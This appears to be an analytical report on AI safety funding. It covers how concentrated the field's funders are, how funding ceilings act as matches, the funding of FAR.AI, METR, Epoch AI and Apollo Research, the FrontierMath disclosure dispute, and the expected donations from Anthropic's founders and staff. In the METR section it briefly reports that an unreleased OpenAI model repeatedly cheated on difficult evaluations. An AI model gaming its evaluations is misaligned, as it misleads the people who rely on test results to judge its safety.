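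| Estimate | Main funder's share | Most that groups taking up to half from it can receive | Most that groups taking up to a third from it can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism, 2023 | 89% | 22% | 17% |
| AI safety, 2025 | 72% | 56% | 42% |
| AI safety, 2026 (expected) | 56% | 88% | 66% |

The limit applies to money, not to the number of groups. Suppose one funder provides $89 million of a field's $100 million. It gives $20 million to each of four large groups, which have no other income, and spreads the remaining $9 million over 40 small groups with budgets of $500,000 each, covering only 45% of their income. Then 40 of the 44 groups would be diversified, but the four large groups would have most of the money and probably most of the jobs.

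The 2023 estimate also left out $318 million that GiveWell directed, because many of its donors were outside the movement. Including it would lower Open Philanthropy's share to about 63%, or somewhat above that after accounting for the money Open Philanthropy gave through GiveWell. The additional donors would not help an AI safety group, because they mostly pay for health programmes in poor countries. The estimate also left out outside donors who care about AI, who are more relevant.

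It was not specific to AI safety, and the field has gained funders since. The 2026 estimates allow far more diversification than the 2023 one, but they include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which a group that tests OpenAI's models might have to refuse. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 65%. Coefficient Giving also expected to grow by half in each of the next two years, from more than $1 billion a year across all causes, according to a BusinessDay column about an interview with Alexander Berger. If its AI giving grew by half in 2027, the other funders would have to give about $1.2 billion, up from $780 million, to keep its share at 56%.

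### Ceilings and matching

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. For these grantees, another donor's gift can work like a match. Suppose a policy group wants to spend $4 million a year and will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures, which is willing to give more. If other donors provide $1.5 million, the group can accept only $1.5 million from Good Ventures, for a total of $3 million. A new donor's gift of $500,000 would let the group accept another $500,000 from Good Ventures and reach its full budget. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, and has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches too.

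With a ceiling of c, each outside dollar releases a match of c/(1 − c) dollars, which is $1 at 50%, about 67 cents at 40% and 50 cents at one third. An outside dollar releases nothing if the ceiling isn't what limits the group's funding. If Good Ventures would have filled the rest of the budget anyway, a new donor's gift only saves Good Ventures money.

Good Ventures would otherwise have given the released dollar to someone else, so the donor's gift adds something only if the group uses that money better than Good Ventures' next choice would have. Coefficient Giving says it can typically find outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, and cites matches as one reason. Donors should ask which grants those are and whether a ceiling actually limits them.

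A ceiling also magnifies losses. If the new donor in the example leaves, the group also has to give up $500,000 from Good Ventures, and its budget falls by $1 million. The LTFF had the same problem when Open Philanthropy was matching its donations. A sensible board would probably suspend the ceiling for a year instead of laying off staff to meet it.

AI safety groups could not all cap the share of income they take from Coefficient Giving without losing much of its funding. By the bulletin's estimates, other funders gave about $154 million in 2025. If every group had refused to take more than half of its income from Coefficient Giving, that funder could have given away only about $154 million of its $400 million. MATS, which received 96% of its 2025 income from Coefficient Giving, evidently had no such limit.

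### FAR.AI: several grantmakers

FAR.AI named five principal supporters when it announced its $30 million in commitments: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. It did not publish how much each gave. If each had given a fifth, FAR.AI's HHI by funder would be 0.20. If one had given 80% and the others 5% each, it would be 0.65.

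The second case is probably closer to the truth. SFF spread its 2025 grants over dozens of recipients and Schmidt Sciences gave less in total, so neither is likely to have provided most of FAR.AI's money. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source of the largest share. It has also funded the Georgetown centre, so the five supporters are not fully independent.

According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI wanted diversified funding partly to withstand changes in the funding environment. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. A research group that doubles its payroll as soon as it finds new funders may be no safer, because it then needs all of them. It will also have more applications and reports to write, and some of the money may come with restrictions, as Schmidt Sciences' grants do.

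The AI Safety Fund raises another problem because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, supports it. FAR.AI's new governance team plans to develop ways to verify AI developers' safety claims, so companies are indirectly helping to fund an organization that may check their claims. A shared fund protects the grantee's independence better than a direct payment from one company, since no single company chooses the grantee, but it helps less when the grantee's criticism applies to the whole industry.

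### METR: donors from outside, and no company money

METR grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that returned its FTX grant. In 2024, METR won what it calls its first institutional-scale funding through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the project raised about $38 million for METR and the RAND Corporation to work together on tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, half as much as SFF recommended to all its grantees in 2025. The Audacious Project's other grantees that year included Food4Education and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation, so most of this money would probably not have gone to AI safety otherwise.

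METR now lists donors as varied as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, the British government's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It does not publish amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether it still has one main funder.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies developing the most advanced models. This rule was looser in 2025, when METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that METR was open to gifts from AI lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

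The stricter rule is easier to explain to sceptics, but it excludes people who understand METR's work and can afford to support it. METR also has to compete with those companies for staff. Barnes wrote in the same post that fundraising partly limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers in 2026 despite the money it had raised.

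METR does accept free use of AI models from the companies it assesses, including what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units in which companies measure and bill for the use of a model. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company stopped providing them, METR could have to buy them itself, leaving a large gap in its budget, as losing a funder would. An HHI based on METR's donations would not show this risk. METR also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law.

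Access to unreleased models may matter more than the tokens. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article, argues that METR solved its funding dependence but still relies on companies for access, which they can withdraw after a critical report. The worry is fair, although the article's funding figures contradict one another and it gives no example of a company withdrawing access for this reason. METR has published unwelcome findings, including that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations, but outsiders can't know whether it has ever softened a finding.

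### Epoch AI: paid work and FrontierMath

Epoch AI still gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, which total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Its latest payment, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the $68 million it committed over three years.

Epoch AI does not publish what its clients pay, but paid work probably provided less than a fifth of its income in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and collaborators, 40% more than in 2024, which makes about $17.7 million over the two years. The listed donations for those years total about $14.2 million. The remaining $3.5 million, or a fifth, covers paid work, smaller donors and any gifts without a listed amount. This estimate is rough because the dates on the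 list may not match the years in which Epoch AI counted the money.

For that money, Epoch AI completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025 with 21 full-time staff. If each took one person three months, they would have used about 15% of the staff's time. Some of this was work Epoch AI wanted to do anyway. Google DeepMind paid for a study of how to combine scores from many tests, which helped Epoch AI create its own index of AI capabilities.

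The best-known commission, FrontierMath, caused the most trouble. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. Under the contract, OpenAI owned the problems, and Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

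In January 2025, a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many people who had worked on the benchmark did not know about OpenAI's funding. The post also said that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and believed the problems would stay private. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder. Some might have refused if they had known that an AI company would have the problems and most of the answers.

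Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in the comments. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch AI published later, acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling all of them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI's need for OpenAI's money explains why it accepted a secrecy clause, but not why it didn't tell so many contributors even that much.

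The dispute was also about whether o3's score could be trusted. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters wanted this in writing, and one pointed out that OpenAI could still use the problems to decide which version of a model to develop further. The contractor had not claimed that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said he could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the public presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful".

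Epoch AI responded with a plan for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. A company that has the statements could try to solve the problems itself, although this is much harder than looking up the answers. Romer also criticized Epoch AI's explanations as confusing, because Besiroglu had written as if the holdout set existed while the lead mathematician was still preparing it.

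#### What changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they started work, and to publish both. It now lists its funders and clients on its website, and its page for Tier 4, the harder set of FrontierMath problems, discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, but Epoch AI held back 20 of the 50 problems, a larger share than the 50 it held back from the original 300.

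Epoch AI went further with its next benchmark, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer program can check. *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark and will sell access to the checking programs to anyone. Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot. At the launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Selling to anyone reduces a customer's control over the work, but Epoch AI will depend on OpenAI for this revenue until others buy.

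Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidize its clients. It also prefers work it can publish and considers whether it will have full control over what it writes. These rules would have helped with FrontierMath only if they had also covered ownership and the right to name the client.

Epoch AI has another financial tie to its subject through its diversified portfolio, which includes AI and chip companies. It argues that gains on these investments would give it more money when its work mattered most. But if technology shares fell sharply, its savings would shrink while its donors and clients were also losing money.

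### Turning a nonprofit into a company

Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, has gone further than Epoch AI in charging for its work. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors and make a profit but is legally committed to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit could not easily meet it at scale. To build a product for monitoring AI agents, it raised money from investors including Macroscopic Ventures, which also appears in the table of AI safety funders.

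The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property, which donors had paid to develop, at a price set by an outside valuer. Apollo Research reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The board had only three seats when Apollo announced this, so the other two directors could outvote the independent one. Apollo still expected philanthropy to pay for some of its governance work and research.

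Luthien, a much smaller AI safety group, also became a public benefit corporation in 2026. It explained that grant cycles moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, and that it was still waiting for the American tax authority to approve its charitable status (Luthien, 2026). It had also joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. Converting can spare a group the wait for grants, but its investors will eventually want a return.

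### When the payer is the subject

Apollo Research and METR both assess AI companies' models, but they disagree about who should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should model themselves on established industries and generally be paid market rates by the companies that hire them. The table compares Apollo Research's and METR's published rules with Epoch AI's.

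| | Payment from AI companies for work | Other money from them | Remaining ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No, for risk assessments | No company funding, and no gifts from employees of frontier companies | Free tokens and access to models |
| Apollo Research | Yes, at market rates, and never dependent on the result | No separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Repeat business |
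| Epoch AI | Yes, at or above consultants' rates | No published ban | Shares in AI and chip companies |

Apollo Research also excludes staff who have a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. These precautions guard against direct bribery better than against the wish to be hired again. An evaluator that earns $1 million a year from one company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if no single payment depends on a favourable result. METR doesn't have that reason, but it needs cooperation from the companies it evaluates, so it may still have to be tactful.

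Refusing company money doesn't settle doubts about independence either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations. He argued that many of the members had grown with effective altruism funding, and that the same people moved between evaluators, AI companies and funders. For example, the chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, had worked at both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Experienced people in a small technical field will often have worked for several of these organizations, but donors who know one another may still not judge independently, as may have happened when funders refused the Center for AI Policy.

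The question of payment became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI quickly followed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. If companies want many more evaluations, METR will need more donations to do its share of them, while Apollo Research can charge for its work.

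## Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff: many donors, one source of wealth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. About half of its 5,300 employees take part in a programme for donating their shares, and its founders have promised to give away most of theirs. AI safety nonprofits that have relied on one or two large funders may soon have hundreds of new donors to approach, but nearly all of them hold their wealth in the same company.

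### What they have promised

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 on 23 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the expected giving into a company fund, staff donations and the founders' pledges.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or file public tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Anthropic has not said when it will start making payments.

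Staff choose their own charities, and Anthropic matches their donations. It adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each share given by those whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later. Using a price of about $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the match would add $53 billion. At $87.64 a share, the estimates would be roughly $21 billion and $49 billion.

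The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing calls these pledges voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not settled on dates or recipients. They have little reason to keep shares for the sake of control, because each founder can give away up to 98% of their stake and still help decide how to vote the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes.

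Little of this money is available yet. Most shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, which runs to mid-May 2027. The founders agreed to wait up to 365 days, although some of their shares may be released around the 180-day mark. However, staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and some shareholders had already sold shares in April, when Anthropic arranged a sale at $25.91 each.

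Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that staff donated shares to charity in August and that Anthropic matched the gifts in October with about 28 million of its own shares, then worth $2 billion. If the match averaged 2.3 to 1, as TechCrunch's estimates imply, staff gave about 12 million shares, and the gifts and match totaled about $2.9 billion. Some of this is presumably in donor-advised funds, since Anthropic works with companies that run them, but the balance is not public.

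It is also unclear how much has reached AI safety groups. Anthropic's own announced gifts have mostly gone elsewhere, including $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The gift closest to AI safety is $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the staff money would go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism.

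The company fund, staff pledges and match were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. If 1% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $144 million a year, or about 8% of the 2026 total in the funder table near the start. If 10% did, it would add about $1.4 billion a year and nearly double the field's income.

### Pledges, shares and cash

When a nonprofit hears that a donor has "committed" money, it needs to know what the donor has actually done. The table uses the price on 23 November.

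| Kind of money | Approximate size | If the share price halves | What the giver can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Halves | Everything, including whether to give |
| Staff pledges and the match | $70 billion | Halves | Staff may not follow through, and then no match is due |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Halves | Timing and recipients |
| Shares already given in August, with the match | $3.5 billion | Halves, unless the charity has sold them | Usually only when a donor-advised fund pays out, and to whom |
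| Cash granted to a nonprofit | Depends on the grant | No change | Almost nothing |

The August gifts may overlap with the staff pledges, so the rows should not be added together.

Most of the confusion is likely to come from donor-advised funds. Donors generally can't take back money they give to these funds, but the funds have no annual payout requirement. A donor could give $5 million to one in 2027, tell an AI safety group that the money is set aside for its kind of work, and make no grants until 2032. If the fund still held Anthropic shares, the $5 million could have fallen to $2 million by then.

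### Why many donors may not mean diversified money

Suppose a research group raises $2 million a year from 50 Anthropic employees who give $40,000 each. Its HHI by funder is 0.02, compared with about 0.92 for MATS in 2025. If one donor loses interest, the group loses 2% of its income. Having many donors protects the group against a decision like Good Ventures' in 2024.

Having 50 donors gives no protection against a fall in Anthropic's share price, which would make all of them poorer on the same day. As in the earlier calculation for linked funders, 50 donors who share one risk can all leave as easily as one. The price has risen so quickly that it could fall a long way without a catastrophe for the company. A return to the $58.90 a share that investors paid in May 2026 would cut the 23 November value by a third, and a return to February's price would cut it by 70%.

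Giving could also fall by a larger percentage than the share price. An employee with 50,000 shares might want to keep $2 million for a house and savings and give away the rest. At $90 a share, her holding is worth $4.5 million and she can give $2.5 million, ignoring tax. If the price falls by a third to $60, her holding is worth $3 million and she can give $1 million, which is 60% less. Someone who had pledged a fixed number of shares and kept the pledge would cut back less.

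Some of the field's existing funders also have a stake in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor, as were Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who moved their stake to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A group that added donations from Anthropic staff to its existing support from SFF and Coefficient Giving might therefore be less diversified than it looks.

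The damage from a fall in Anthropic's share price would depend on the cause. On 23 November, Anthropic's shares dropped 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose about 6%, so the company can do badly when other technology companies do well. Good Ventures could probably keep giving if the problem were confined to Anthropic. A general slump in AI shares would be worse, because it would also reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and probably shrink many other technology fortunes.

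Donors may also make similar choices because they take advice from the same people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, but that relationships with donors' advisers might matter more. If a few advisers guide hundreds of new donors, a nonprofit that loses one adviser's confidence could lose many gifts at once.

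Anthropic's donors resemble the FTX Future Fund, whose money also depended on the fortunes of one young company and which also encouraged people to leave jobs and start projects, but the differences are large. FTX gave away money that belonged to its customers, while Anthropic's staff are giving shares they earned from a business that took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, so donors and charities can see problems such as its third-quarter operating loss and about $895 billion of commitments to buy or lease, mostly for computing. The giving will be spread over hundreds of people, who usually can't reverse a gift to a charity once it is complete. Clawback is also much less likely, because staff are giving away their own property and the company's match consists of new shares, which take nothing from its creditors. Groups that rely on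 Anthropic donors mainly risk receiving less than they expected.

### Whether the field can use the money well

Some grantmakers doubt that the field has enough people to give the money away carefully. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that between 30 and 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Tyler John, who used to work there, said he had regularly seen promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

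Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that the shortage can be fixed, at least in part. When its technical safety team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and Hazell thought their average quality had stayed about the same. That is the funder's own judgement, and it is too early to see most of the results. The team's three investigators handled about $47 million each. At that rate, another $1.4 billion a year would need about 30 more investigators, at least one and a half times the number Hazell counted in the whole field. Small grants would need even more investigators, since checking a $50,000 project can take nearly as long as checking a $500,000 one.

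Others are more optimistic. Alexander Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that there was plenty of room for other organizations and approaches. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects people who work in AI to give quickly because they see its effects every day, though he has a business interest in their doing so. A larger number of independent donors could also support work that Good Ventures won't.

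Some critics worry less about how much money there will be than about where it will go. On the Effective Altruism Forum, several people predicted that Anthropic money would favour technical research that fits the company's approach and leave out campaigns to slow or stop AI development. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says more generally that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Groups that evaluate Anthropic's models have a more direct conflict of interest, and METR already refuses gifts from Anthropic employees.

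A related claim is that AI safety research charities now have plenty of money while 501(c)(4) advocacy groups are still short. The rules for the new money would widen any such gap. Anthropic has said it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and its staff match appears to cover only gifts to charity. If an employee gives $10,000 in shares to a research charity with a three-to-one match, the charity gets $40,000. An unmatched gift of the same shares to a 501(c)(4) provides only $10,000. Even an employee who thought lobbying was three times as valuable per dollar would do better to give to research.

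The claim is only partly true of research charities. Redwood Research, Epoch AI and FAR.AI have commitments worth tens of millions of dollars, but AI Safety Camp was still trying to raise $90,000 in 2026. Among advocacy groups, the Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money, but Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action shows that advocacy can attract very large gifts. Anthropic has its own views on AI regulation, so its gift may do little for groups that want stricter rules than it does.

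### Planning during an expansion

A nonprofit can take the new money and still prepare to lose it. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year from its existing funders, and Anthropic donors give it another $2 million a year in 2027 and 2028. It could spend everything and double its budget, or it could raise its spending to $3 million a year and save the rest, building a $2 million reserve by the end of 2028. The table shows what would happen in 2029 if the share price had fallen.

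| What happens in 2029 | Income | Group that spends $4 million, with no reserve | Group that spends $3 million, with a $2 million reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gifts fall by 60% | $2.8 million | Must cut 30% at once | Can cover the gap for ten years |
| New gifts stop | $2.0 million | Must cut 50% at once | Can cover the gap for two years |
| New gifts stop and older funders give a quarter less | $1.5 million | Must cut 63% at once | Can cover the gap for 16 months |

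The cautious group does $2 million less work in 2027 and 2028. If those years turn out to matter most for AI safety, that is a serious loss. But the group is only delaying the spending, and the money would be worth more in a slump, when the group could hire good researchers whom others were laying off.

The reserve has to be in something other than Anthropic shares. A group that received $1 million in shares at the close of the first day's trading and kept them would have had about $902,000 two trading days later. Donors can also reduce this risk by asking their donor-advised funds to sell the shares as soon as the rules allow and diversify the proceeds. They can still take years to choose recipients, but a fall in Anthropic's share price will no longer reduce the grants. They will miss any further rise in the price, and employees who believe in the company may not want to sell.

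To match its commitments to the money it has received, a board mostly has to decide which sums to count. Cash in the bank can pay for permanent staff. A signed grant paid in instalments can support a hire if the group has enough in reserve to cover one missed payment. The budget should not include shares in a donor's fund or gifts a donor has only discussed, however likely they seem. Since most staff can't give the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, a group whose money runs out in March needs to raise funds from other donors.

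Groups can still prepare cheaply while they wait, without committing money they don't have. They can draft job descriptions, ask likely mentors or managers whether they would take on more people, and write down what they would do with twice the budget. It also makes sense to get to know donors early. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, warned that charities can look transactional if they approach the newly rich only after a big payday.

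Fixed costs deserve the most caution, because the higher they are, the more a group must cut everything else when its income falls. If a group with a $4 million budget owes $1 million a year in rent and interest, a 30% fall in income forces it to cut the rest of its spending by 40%. If it owes only $200,000, the cut is about 32%. Lightcone's venue is an extreme case of a high fixed cost. In a boom, many groups will want offices in Berkeley or London at the same time, so they may sign long leases at high rents and then try to sublet when nobody else is growing.

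Salaries are harder to treat this way, because short contracts would pass the risk on to workers, as the LTFF's stipends did. Hiring fewer people on proper terms and setting aside severance pay when they start would be fairer. Three months' severance for someone earning $120,000 would cost about $30,000.
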